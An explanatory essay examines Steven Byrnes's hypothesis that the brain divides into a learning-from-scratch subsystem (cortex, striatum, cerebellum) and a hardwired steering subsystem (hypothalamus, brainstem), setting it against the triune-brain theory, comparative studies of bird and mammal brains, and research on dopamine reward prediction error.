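# The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem: does the brain divide into a part that learns from scratch and a part that is hardwired to evaluate?

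## What does the model say, and which parts of the brain does it put on each side?

One hypothesis divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, set it out in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he has revised as recently as January 2026. On his account, the learning subsystem makes up more than nine tenths of the human brain. It is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful by learning. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome wires it to run reflexes and instincts and to send out rewards and other teaching signals, which determine how a learning circuit changes.

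Byrnes came to neuroscience through AI. He expects engineers to build AI on the brain's principles one day, and he wants to know what would determine its goals. Six of the fifteen posts are about neuroscience, and a reader can assess them without having a view on AI. The anatomy he relies on is mostly standard, but his division of it into two subsystems is a conjecture that a handful of writers share.

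### The structures

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain's two hemispheres, and people depend on it for perception, language, planning and skilled movement. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, also called isocortex, which has six layers of cells. The hippocampus, a curled strip of simpler cortex on the inner side of each temporal lobe, is needed to form new memories of events and to navigate. The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster of cell groups just in front of the hippocampus, links sights, sounds and smells with fear and other emotions. The striatum lies deep inside each hemisphere and helps an animal select actions and form habits. It sends much of its output to the neighbouring pallidum.

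The cerebellum sits under the back of the hemispheres, keeps movement smooth and well timed, and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. The thalamus, in the middle of the brain, passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex, and from one area of cortex to another. The hypothalamus, a small region directly beneath the thalamus, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature, sleep, hormones and reproduction. The brainstem connects these regions to the spinal cord and controls breathing, swallowing and arousal. Its upper part contains most of the neurons that release dopamine, and the superior colliculus, which turns the eyes and head towards sudden sights and sounds.

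### What "learning from scratch" means

Byrnes sorts these structures by whether they learn from scratch, a property he defines in the series' second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. A circuit learns from scratch if its initial outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and if they become useful only through learning within that animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network with random starting weights fits the definition, as does an empty flash drive. His example from the brain is the hippocampus. Recalling the past helps an animal, but there is nothing to recall until something has happened. Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum all learn from scratch, as elaborate kinds of memory that initially hold nothing useful.

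In Byrnes's model, learning can begin before birth. He often writes "useless at birth" as shorthand but corrects this in a footnote, because a fetus can already learn from sounds, signals from its own organs, its own movements, and perhaps the waves of activity that the retina produces before the eyes have seen anything. This makes the hypothesis harder to test than it looks, since a capable newborn does not refute it. A critic would have to show both that a newborn's ability owed nothing to learning in the womb and that the cortex, striatum or cerebellum produced it, because the model sets no limit on how capable the brainstem is at birth.

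Nor does "from scratch" mean "blank slate". Byrnes lists four things that the genome may supply to a learning circuit:

- a learning rule, which fixes how neurons or their connections change for good, and under what conditions;
- an inference rule, which fixes what signals the circuit sends out now, given its inputs and whatever it has learned so far;
- an architecture, the large-scale wiring plan that joins the parts of the circuit to each other and to the rest of the brain;
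- settings, such as a faster or slower rate of learning in one region than in another. These can shift with age, as in the sensitive periods of childhood, or from moment to moment under chemical signals such as acetylcholine.

Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch excludes useful content that sits in the adjustable connections before any learning. It doesn't require the learning rules to be simple or uniform. If 50,000 patches of cortex ran 50,000 quite different learning rules, he would still say that the cortex learned from scratch. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one algorithm, but that is a separate hypothesis.

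A commenter on the post questioned the word "before", asking exactly when a brain counts as initialised. It might be when the first synapses form, when surplus cells die off, at birth, or when the senses start to send signals. The commenter argued that growth and refinement overlap, so classifying a given step as one or the other is a matter of taste. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment, asking whether a program that did the same useful computations as the neocortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. This clarifies what he means, but nobody can yet apply the test to living tissue.

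The same reader doubted that learning everything from scratch would be practical for any animal. The reader pointed out that engineers made progress in image recognition once they replaced networks in which every unit connects to every other with convolutional networks, whose architecture favours patterns among neighbouring pixels. Byrnes argued that the example supports his own view, and he has the better argument here. A convolutional network also starts with random weights. It learns faster because its architecture suits images, and his model allows the genome to supply architecture.

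### Instinct, plasticity and the single adjustable variable

Byrnes argues that the brain can have instincts even if most of it learns from scratch, though people often take that hypothesis as a claim for "nurture". First, the steering subsystem can contain instincts, and some of them work without any help from the cortex: mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to another brainstem circuit that makes them run. Second, a learning circuit need not learn about the outside world. A bird might have a hardwired sense of what a good song sounds like but no hardwired instructions for singing one. It would learn to sing by trial and error, and a naturalist would rightly call the result an instinct.

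Byrnes says that bird is invented. Real young songbirds store a memory of an older bird's song and compare their own attempts with it, as Adam Marblestone describes in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. So experience shapes both the bird's singing and the standard it judges that singing by, and the innate part may be little more than the urge to copy.

Plasticity, or lasting change in the nervous system, is a broader category than learning from scratch. Byrnes points out that almost every computer program has values that change as it runs. A video game keeps count of a player's health and belongings, but the counter isn't a learning algorithm. He calls the brain's equivalents "idiosyncratic mutable variables." His usual example is a connection in the rodent hypothalamus that strengthens as the animal wins fights and makes it more aggressive.

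Two questions separate the cases. The first is how many quantities change with experience, which may be as few as one or, in a trained network, hundreds, thousands or millions. The second is whether a bigger version would work better after training. A bigger network probably would, but the question makes no sense for a tally of fights. The chemistry at the synapse doesn't help distinguish the cases, since the same mechanism could serve either purpose. Byrnes grants that the two categories blend into each other in principle, but reports that every real case he has looked into fell clearly on one side.

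Without this distinction, the many reports of plasticity in the hypothalamus would contradict the model. The distinction lets the model accommodate small adjustments in the steering subsystem, but not rich, many-dimensional learning. Defenders of the model will be tempted to dismiss each awkward finding as one more variable, and the only real protection against this is to measure how much the circuit in question can store.

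### Where the line runs

According to the present form of the hypothesis, the whole cortex, the whole striatum and the cerebellum learn from scratch, while the hypothalamus and the brainstem do not. "Cortex" here means everything that grows from the embryonic region called the pallium: the neocortex, the hippocampus, part of the amygdala and a few smaller areas. "Striatum" also has a broad meaning here, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and another part of the amygdala. Byrnes groups a few small structures with the hypothalamus and the brainstem, including the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum.

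The cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the volume of the human brain, and the cerebellum about 10% in adults. These add up to roughly 90%, so whether the total is "over 90%", as Byrnes writes, depends on how the figures were rounded.

Byrnes has made one important change to this division. In the first version of the post, he put the entire telencephalon (the part of the embryonic brain that becomes the two hemispheres), the thalamus and the cerebellum on the learning side, which he estimated made up 96% of the brain. In July 2024 he removed the pallidum and the thalamus from that side. The pallidum is one of the anatomist Larry Swanson's three divisions of the telencephalon, along with the cortex and striatum. Byrnes had come to think that parts of the pallidum are an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. He writes that other parts could go on either side, depending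 on where one draws the boundary between a learning circuit and its inputs and outputs.

The thalamus raises the same difficulty. Byrnes still thinks that one of its main jobs is to help run the cortex's learning algorithm, but he removed it from the learning subsystem because it does other things too and he did not want to claim too much. Randall O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, proposes how that help might work. Certain thalamic cells receive many weak inputs from higher areas of cortex, which together predict what is about to happen. They also receive a few very strong inputs from a lower area, which fire in bursts and push the cells to represent what did happen. The cells' activity moves from prediction to outcome over roughly a fifth of a second. They send both states back to the cortex, where the change between them strengthens or weakens connections. If O'Reilly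 is right, that part of the thalamus arguably belongs on the learning side. He says his account is the only one that holds up at every level from mathematics to chemistry, which proponents of rival mechanisms would dispute.

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, biologists at the Broad Institute, have since adopted both of Byrnes's terms but divide the brain slightly differently. Their preprint, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, puts the pallidum on the steering side.

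| Structure | Byrnes, 2022 | Byrnes, since July 2024 | Chen and Macosko, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, hippocampus | learning | learning | learning |
| Striatum | learning | learning | learning |
| Cerebellum | learning | learning | learning |
| Amygdala | learning | learning, part with the cortex and part with the striatum | not named |
| Thalamus | learning | no longer on the learning side, though it helps the cortex learn | not assigned |
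| Pallidum | learning | partly steering, partly open | steering |
| Hypothalamus, brainstem | steering | steering | steering |
| Learning side's share of volume | 96% | over 90% | no figure |

Byrnes also expects small exceptions. The olfactory bulb, for instance, grows from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex but may work more like a piece of thalamus. An exception that small would be a minor problem for the model, but a large region of cortex that produced useful behaviour without having learned it would be a serious one.

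He also compares brain volumes across species. The third post of the series, *Two subsystems*, gives the telencephalon's share of the whole brain as 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He takes this to suggest that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour needs a very large learning subsystem. The trend is suggestive, but the telencephalon is only a stand-in for the learning subsystem, since it includes the pallidum and leaves out the cerebellum. Size also doesn't show whether a piece of tissue learns from scratch.

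### What the steering subsystem does

Byrnes calls the contents of the steering subsystem "business logic", a programmers' term for the parts of a program that carry out specific real-world rules, such as which form a company must attach to a tax return in California. A genome also needs specific rules, such as raising goosebumps when the body is cold, or contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones to vomit. Another rule is to respond to underfeeding by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for finding food, and cutting back on growth and fertility.

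The steering subsystem is named for its role in rewarding the cortex. Byrnes supposes that the cortex runs broadly similar algorithms in squirrels and humans. The two end up with different skills largely because different signals train them. In his deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, and a person's rewards gaining social status.

The steering subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, and taste has both an area of cortex and a separate nucleus in the lower brainstem. Byrnes argues that this duplication is necessary, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited it as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Natural selection might, for instance, favour mice that flee when a dark shape expands in the upper part of their view. If the visual cortex learns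 from scratch, some of its neurons may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but which ones depends on the individual mouse's history. The genome cannot specify a connection from those neurons to an escape response, but it can specify one from a detector that it builds in the brainstem. The cortex can learn patterns too specific for evolution to have built in, such as the smell of one individual tree.

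The argument is sound if its premise is true, but the existence of two sets of sensory circuits is weak evidence for that premise, because Linden's explanation predicts them equally well. The argument also raises a problem for Byrnes, because hardwired circuits have no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce, yet people want and dread such things. To explain this, he proposes learned circuits called thought assessors, which predict how the steering subsystem is about to respond to the current thought.

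### Who holds this view, and who rejects it

Byrnes credits Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who writes about the brain, with pushing him towards the two-part picture. Hawkins contrasts a "new brain" that learns with an "old brain" that supplies the drives, but Byrnes rejects the evolutionary story behind those labels. The closest match he has found in print is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), in which George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into "soft-wired" and "hard-wired" domains along a similar boundary. O'Reilly, who like Byrnes has a post at the Astera Institute, writes that human cognitive functions emerge over years of learning in the neocortex. According to Byrnes, O'Reilly has also said explicitly in an interview that the cortex learns from scratch.

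Marblestone, a former member of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, is the most prominent advocate. He proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex. He regards Byrnes's model as a remarkable synthesis but "far from validated in its details". Chen and Macosko bring expertise in cell types that Byrnes lacks, but they credit him with inspiring the concept and helping them during the writing, and they thank Marblestone for conversations. Because these researchers talk to each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than if several laboratories had reached the same view independently.

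Byrnes surveys the opposition himself, and describes his survey as a caricature. In it, the researchers most likely to reject his view of the cortex are those who believe in evolved modules, which are circuits that natural selection has specialised for particular mental tasks. He names Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind as a kind of probabilistic program. He admires evolutionary psychology as a subject but thinks its practitioners have built it on a mistaken framework. He agrees with them that humans have many evolved social instincts, but disagrees about where in the brain those instincts are.

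Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", picturing the cortex as a network that evolution has already trained, so that it can produce useful behaviour from the start and needs only adjustment during life. This directly contradicts learning from scratch. Byrnes also counts as implicit opponents those who discuss learning and innateness for the brain as a whole, such as Anthony Zador in a 2019 critique of pure learning. That seems too broad, and Byrnes partly concedes this, since he suspects that most of them never considered that the cortex and the brainstem might differ on this point.

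Byrnes finds it hard to say whether his hypothesis is mainstream. When he asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date review of the evidence, the veteran suggested a book from about 25 years earlier and explained that neuroscientists had tired of "nature versus nurture" in the 1990s and moved on. Byrnes is quite confident in the hypothesis. He says this is mainly because he has assumed it for years while trying to explain one fact after another about the brain and behaviour, and has not got stuck. But a theory's author is poorly placed to judge that sort of success, and a flexible enough theory might be made to fit any fact.

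## Is this the discredited "triune brain" under another name?

The two-part model resembles an older theory that biologists have long rejected. In the 1960s the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that evolution built the human brain in three layers, one at a time. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised this "triune brain" in the 1970s. *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, partly blames Sagan for the common belief that everyone has a reptile inside their head. Byrnes calls the theory "rubbish" but admits that his own account has echoes of it.

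### MacLean's layers and what sank them

MacLean's innermost layer, the reptilian brain, consisted of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum and the pallidum. Around it he placed the limbic system, made up of the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus. The outer layer was the neocortex, which he credited with abstract planning, tool-making, language and self-awareness. He thought the layers had never fully merged. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, he regarded them as semi-independent brains, each with "its own special intelligence", its own subjectivity and its own memory.

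The fossil record and the brains of living animals contradict this history. The earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, long before reptiles existed. Byrnes, citing Cisek's *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019), writes that the first vertebrates had forerunners of all three layers half a billion years ago. One of these forerunners was the pallium, from which the mammalian cortex grows. The neocortex is therefore a mammalian version of something that fish, frogs and lizards also have.

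Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, report that researchers who study nervous system evolution unanimously agree on this point, while introductory psychology textbooks still teach the opposite. They also reject psychologists' inference from the layers that newer structures gave animals newer and more complex mental functions. Freethought Blogs' *Psychologists don't really believe that, do they?* (2020) reproduces one of their examples, in which the most widely used introductory psychology textbook describes sharks as primitive animals whose "not-so-complex brain primarily regulates basic survival functions". But living sharks are not ancestors of humans. Their lineage has been evolving for as long as ours since the two separated, and they too have a pallium.

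Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montréal, wants to replace the layers with theories of behaviour that start from the simple control systems of early animals and add each change in the order it evolved. He expects this to yield more accurate categories than the functions neuroscientists have inherited from psychology. His own sketch starts with feedback control, in which an animal acts on the world, senses the result and adjusts, and then follows how vertebrates built on it.

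Byrnes takes his evolutionary history of the brain from Cisek, but he didn't derive his two subsystems from it. He sorts brain tissue by the kind of algorithm it runs, and "learning" is the sort of functional category that Cisek distrusts. Evolutionary evidence can therefore rule out MacLean's triune brain without giving much support to Byrnes's division.

### What other vertebrates share with mammals

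Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours early in vertebrate history, so a feature they share with mammals is probably about as old as vertebrates. One such feature is the way the pallium gets its inhibitory neurons, which quieten the cells they connect to. In mammals, these neurons form in a neighbouring region beneath the pallium and then migrate into it. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that found the same migration, and matching subtypes of cell, in lampreys, amphibians, lizards and turtles.

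The lamprey's pallium is a serious problem for the idea that evolution added a cortex on top of a finished reptilian brain. It is much weaker evidence for Byrnes's view, because matching inhibitory cells don't show that a lamprey's pallium learns, let alone that it learns from scratch.

Excitatory neurons, which drive the cells they connect to, have a more complicated history. Three studies published in *Science* in 2025, including that of Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, compared these neurons in mammals and birds, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. Birds have no layered cortex. Their pallium consists mostly of dense clusters of cells, the largest of which form a bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Yet some birds rival monkeys and apes in intelligence, and birds' sensory circuits closely resemble those of mammals. In both groups, one neuron receives signals from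 the thalamus, a second integrates them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Biologists have argued for decades over whether the two groups inherited this circuit or evolved it separately.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced how the sensory circuit forms in chick and mouse embryos. They injected a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA, which marked the neurons forming at that time, and later checked where those neurons had settled. The neurons that receive signals from the thalamus are the first to form in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but in the mouse cortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse become integrators in the upper layers, whereas the last to form in the chick's ridge take no part in the sensory circuit. A single stem cell in the mouse can produce every type of neuron in the circuit, but the chick needs at least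 two groups of stem cells in different places. The chick's groups lie in a part of the pallium that, in mammals, mostly gives rise to olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala.

They conclude that the circuits most likely evolved separately and came to resemble each other because they do similar work. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), their co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Their case is also stronger because nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and later researchers could not confirm an early report of one in bony fish.

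The conclusion depends on the assumption that inherited circuits must develop in the same way, which some biologists reject. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out common inheritance. The geckos they studied complicate the conclusion. These lizards have two such circuits, and the lower one forms in the same order as the bird's ridge, but the upper one forms in the same order as the mammalian cortex, as one would expect if reptiles and mammals had inherited it from a shared ancestor.

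The other two teams compared the cells themselves. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) measured gene activity in 91,829 cell nuclei from the chicken pallium and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron had a clear match in the mouse. So did the main cells of the striatum, which the team had partly collected by accident. The chicken's hippocampus contained at least two of the subdivisions found in a mammal's. Most excitatory neurons outside the hippocampus had diverged, although some in the mesopallium, a region in the upper part of the ridge, resembled neurons in the deep layers of mammalian cortex.

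Zaremba and colleagues also found that a neuron's embryonic origin does not determine what type of cell it becomes. The nidopallium and hyperpallium, two regions of the bird pallium, develop from separate parts of the embryo, and most of their cells still differ shortly before hatching. In adults, however, the two regions share several cell types, and within these types the team found almost no genes that distinguished one region's cells from the other's. They suggest that the regions became similar because both process sensory signals.

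Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained neural networks to recognise a cell's type from its enhancers, the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular kinds of cell. Networks trained only on mouse or human cells could sort chicken cells into the right broad classes. Inhibitory neurons and supporting cells again matched closely across species, and excitatory neurons matched least.

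The two teams disagree about how far the remaining similarities go. Hecker and colleagues found that neurons in the upper layers of mammalian cortex most resemble those of the bird's nidopallium and hyperpallium. Zaremba and colleagues found only a faint resemblance there and doubt that it reflects common descent, because the chicken cells were more similar to lizard cells, which looked more like cells in the mouse's olfactory cortex or amygdala. The three studies are not all independent, since Fernando García-Moreno led the embryo study and co-supervised that of Zaremba and colleagues. A later comparison, *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, still describes the debate over how vertebrate forebrains correspond as unresolved.

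The findings give Byrnes's account mixed support. The hippocampus, the striatum and the inhibitory neurons of the pallium look old, as the account requires. But the excitatory neurons have changed most, and according to most theories of cortical learning, the connections among them store what an animal learns. If mammals and birds evolved their sensory circuits separately, they may also have evolved parts of their learning algorithms separately. The human cortex could still learn from scratch, but it would be harder to argue that it does so by a method dating from the first vertebrates. None of the three teams tested how these circuits learn.

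### Byrnes's reply, and what brain ratios can show

Byrnes thinks the first vertebrates already had simpler forms of both subsystems, with an early pallium that learned from scratch and an early brainstem and hypothalamus that steered it. Both subsystems have since grown larger and more complex. On this view, humans have no leftover lizard brain, because the human steering subsystem has been changing for as long as the cortex has.

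Animals that have the same basic brain parts can have them in very different proportions. Byrnes cites telencephalon shares ranging from 22% of the brain in frogs to 87% in humans. The human telencephalon is almost seven times the size of the rest of the brain, the chimpanzee's is nearly four times, the crocodile's about four fifths, and the frog's little more than a quarter. The difference between humans and chimpanzees is therefore larger than it looks from their percentages, which are only eight points apart.

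These figures don't support Byrnes's claim that both subsystems expanded. If the brainstem and hypothalamus grew tenfold while the telencephalon grew fiftyfold, their share of the brain would fall, as it would if they had not grown at all. To settle the question, he would need absolute sizes or, better, a count of the cell types and circuits in each species.

The figures also cannot serve as a history. Frogs, crocodiles and chimpanzees are all living animals, and ordering them by telencephalon share suggests a ladder with humans at the top, the picture that Cesario and colleagues want psychologists to abandon. The parrots on Byrnes's list help to correct this. Their share is close to that of chimpanzees, though their lineage separated from that of mammals 320 million years ago, so a very large telencephalon must have evolved more than once. This is better evidence that telencephalon size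 is linked to flexible behaviour than any sequence from frog to human. Volume is still a crude measure, since researchers attribute the intelligence of birds partly to how densely their brain cells are packed, as Zaremba and colleagues note.

### The insect mushroom body

Byrnes traces the division even further back, to before vertebrates existed. Insects have a structure called the mushroom body. Fruit flies need it to learn which smells predict food or harm, and its main cells draw their inputs largely at random. He suggests that the mushroom body and the human cortex both descend from a learning structure in the last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates, which he dates to about 700 million years ago. In the fly, smell signals go to both the mushroom body and another region, the lateral horn. Byrnes sees this as matching his principle that each subsystem needs its own sensory input.

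He says that little is known about that ancestor, and that he knows even less than the specialists. As a check he looked at *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm with a much simpler nervous system. Ha and colleagues reported in 2010 that the worm has one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses. This fits his account better than "evolutionary pretraining", which would suggest a single pathway. But he does not know whether the worm's learning pathway starts from scratch.

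Two smell pathways are weak evidence of common descent. Any animal that must respond correctly to some smells from the start and learn about others would benefit from having both, so separate lineages could easily have evolved the same arrangement. If Rueda-Alaña and colleagues are right that birds and mammals independently evolved such similar circuits in the 320 million years since their lineages split, then a looser resemblance between insects and vertebrates, which split more than twice as long ago, is little evidence of shared ancestry. Byrnes's argument would lose little without the kinship claim. If insects and vertebrates reached the same division separately, that would suggest it is a good way to build a brain.

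### Which of MacLean's mistakes remain

Byrnes's two subsystems match MacLean's triune brain less closely than he suggests. He says that his steering subsystem looks suspiciously like MacLean's reptilian brain, and his learning subsystem like the limbic system and neocortex together.

| Structure | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | reptilian | steering |
| Basal ganglia | reptilian | striatum: learning; pallidum: partly steering, partly open |
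| Hypothalamus | limbic | steering |
| Hippocampus, amygdala | limbic | learning |
| Neocortex | neomammalian | learning |

Byrnes places the striatum in the learning subsystem and the hypothalamus in the steering subsystem, both of which are unexpected under MacLean's scheme. Researchers can also apply Byrnes's test of whether a structure learns from scratch without knowing when that structure first evolved.

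Byrnes also avoids much of MacLean's psychology. In the textbook picture that Cesario and colleagues criticise, animal drives sit in old structures and reason sits in new ones. Byrnes's steering subsystem contains the innate drives behind guilt, compassion, awe and a sense of fairness, along with hunger and fear, and in his account the cortex has no goals that it could pursue against them. Jeff Hawkins is less consistent. In *A Thousand Brains* he writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values by itself, but elsewhere he identifies "we" with that model and describes us as trapped in a body that an "ignorant brute", the old brain, largely controls. Byrnes objects that a model without goals could not hope for a better future or resent the brainstem for spoiling it. He thinks even the wish to understand the universe ultimately depends on the steering subsystem.

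The remaining risk is treating the cortex and the structures beneath it as separable machines. The sensory circuit that mammals, birds and reptiles share begins with signals from the thalamus, and its output goes back to the thalamus, the brainstem and other structures below the pallium. The superior colliculus, which Byrnes puts on the steering side, receives signals from the visual cortex as well as from the eye, so where a person looks next depends on both. In loops like these, the question of which subsystem produced a given movement may have no clear answer. Cisek's approach, which starts from feedback between an animal and its surroundings, would treat the whole loop as the natural unit of study.

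Constant signaling between the two sides is central to Byrnes's model. The model requires only that rich learned content build up on one side and not on the other, and loops between the sides don't contradict that. But the loops make this separation harder to test. If a brainstem circuit responds differently after learning, its own connections may have changed, or the cortex may be sending it different signals. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to record from the circuit while silencing its input from the cortex.

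## How could hardwired signals teach a brain what to want?

Reward is the most important signal between the two subsystems in Byrnes's account of motivation, which builds on an older mathematical theory of reward from neuroscience. That theory explains well how an animal comes to value a light that regularly precedes food, but it explains less well how a person comes to dread debt, a concept no gene could describe. Byrnes's thought assessors are meant to explain cases like this. Marblestone, in his Asterisk essay, calls them the most surprising part of the model.

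### Reward as a teaching signal

The central quantity in the theory is the reward prediction error, the gap between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go. The usual formula comes from a method that computer scientists call temporal-difference learning:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the animal's situation at moment t, and rₜ is the reward it gets at that moment. V(s) is the value of situation s, meaning the future reward the animal expects from it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The error δₜ is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The learner corrects its expectation by the rule V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ, where the learning rate α sets how much each error changes the expectation.

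Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, with γ set to 1 for simplicity. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Over many repetitions, the value spreads back to the light. The monkey cannot predict the light, which now raises its expectation from 0 to 1, producing an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The monkey now expects the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

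*What is intelligence*, in The Transmitter, recounts how Wolfram Schultz's group found this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. Once the monkeys had learned what a visual cue meant, the extra dopamine came with the cue and no longer with the treat. When no treat followed the cue, the neurons' firing fell below its background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, then at the Salk Institute, recognised the temporal-difference error in these results. The match between the formula and the recordings is the best-established step in the argument, and Byrnes did not need to add to it.

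Dopamine neurons also do things that the formula does not predict. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that prediction errors drive much more learning than just the transfer of value from a reward to its cue. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups of these neurons signal what the animal failed to predict, which a single number for "better" or "worse" cannot do. *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice* (Yawata, Shikano and colleagues, 2023) reports dopamine release before unpleasant events that the animals were seeking out.

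*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) tested the formula more directly in three rat experiments. The researchers used light to switch on dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which cues. If a burst of dopamine simply adds value to whatever came before it, the cues should have become valuable in themselves, but they didn't in any of the experiments. Instead, the rats learned what each cue led to, whether a reward or just another cue.

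Byrnes expects the brain to have many teaching signals besides reward, so his view can explain some of this variety. The rat result is harder to reconcile with his view, because his account of long-term motivation needs at least one signal that does attach value to a thought.

Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2022, in which animals learn mainly by looking back. When a reward arrives, the brain works out which events reliably came before it, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. The two accounts are hard to separate because they often predict the same dopamine response. Qian and colleagues tried to separate them with a task in which an animal first learns that a cue predicts a reward and then gets extra rewards at other times, which makes the cue less informative. The cue's effect weakened more when the extra rewards came unannounced than when a different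 cue announced them. They argued that this result fits forward-looking prediction but not the backward-looking account.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the retrospective model against them. Animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, a reward that follows the second cue is still evidence that such cues come before the reward, which partly protects what the animal learned about the first cue. An unannounced reward gives no such protection. This defense is reasonable, but it depends on an extra assumption about how animals group cues, and that assumption needs its own test.

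Both sides agree that dopamine acts as a teaching signal, but they dispute what it computes. Byrnes says it doesn't matter for his purposes whether the signal carries the correct answer, the error, or something closely related.

### Wants that no gene could spell out

A hardwired circuit can detect sugar or warmth and send out a reward, but most of what people want and fear is harder to explain. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone imagined that the AI researcher Yann LeCun was listening and thought Marblestone had described his theory badly. Marblestone would feel ashamed and want to hide. The neurons that stand for "LeCun is annoyed with me" took on that meaning during Marblestone's life, so no gene can connect them to whatever circuit produces shame. For the same reason, no gene can connect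 a mouse's learned visual patterns to its escape response.

Marblestone treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how the symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. Here the question is how a learned idea can set off an innate motive.

### Learning to predict a reflex

Byrnes proposes that a learning circuit finds the right neurons, so the genome doesn't have to. He describes the basic component, a short-term predictor, in the series' fourth post, *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor*. The predictor receives many signals from elsewhere in the brain, which he calls context, and many of them may be irrelevant. It also receives a teaching signal from a hardwired circuit, and it guesses what that signal will be a fraction of a second later.

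His first example is a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and often gets hit in the face half a second later. The golfer soon flinches at the shout. In the simplest version, the connections from any inputs that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the blow grow stronger, until those inputs can trigger the flinch on their own. Some known synapses change strength in this way, depending on the activity of three cells. Learning by example is also faster than learning by reward, because a reward indicates only whether a circuit did well or badly, while the flinch indicates what its output should have been.

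Marblestone used the example of a spider for the same purpose. Something small and dark skitters towards a person, and a hardwired circuit makes them flinch. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just before. Patel asked how this could explain the fear that comes when someone says there is a spider on your back, since the innate circuit never provided a training signal for that sentence. Marblestone answered that the flinch circuit receives only crude signals about moving shapes, while the predictor has access to everything the cortex has learned, including the word "spider".

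In an invented example, a predictor has three inputs: the word "spider", the inside of a garden shed, and a barking dog. Each input is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The prediction p is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are present, and every weight starts at 0. After each trial, the flinch circuit supplies a teaching signal t, which is 1 if the person flinched and 0 if they did not. The weight of each input that was present then changes by α(t − p), where α is 0.5. The prediction can also set off a flinch by itself once it reaches 0.75.

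| Trial | Inputs present | Prediction p | Teaching signal t | Error t − p | Weight of "spider" | Weight of shed | Weight of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "spider", shed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | shed, dog | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | "spider", dog | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | shed, dog | 0.375 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |

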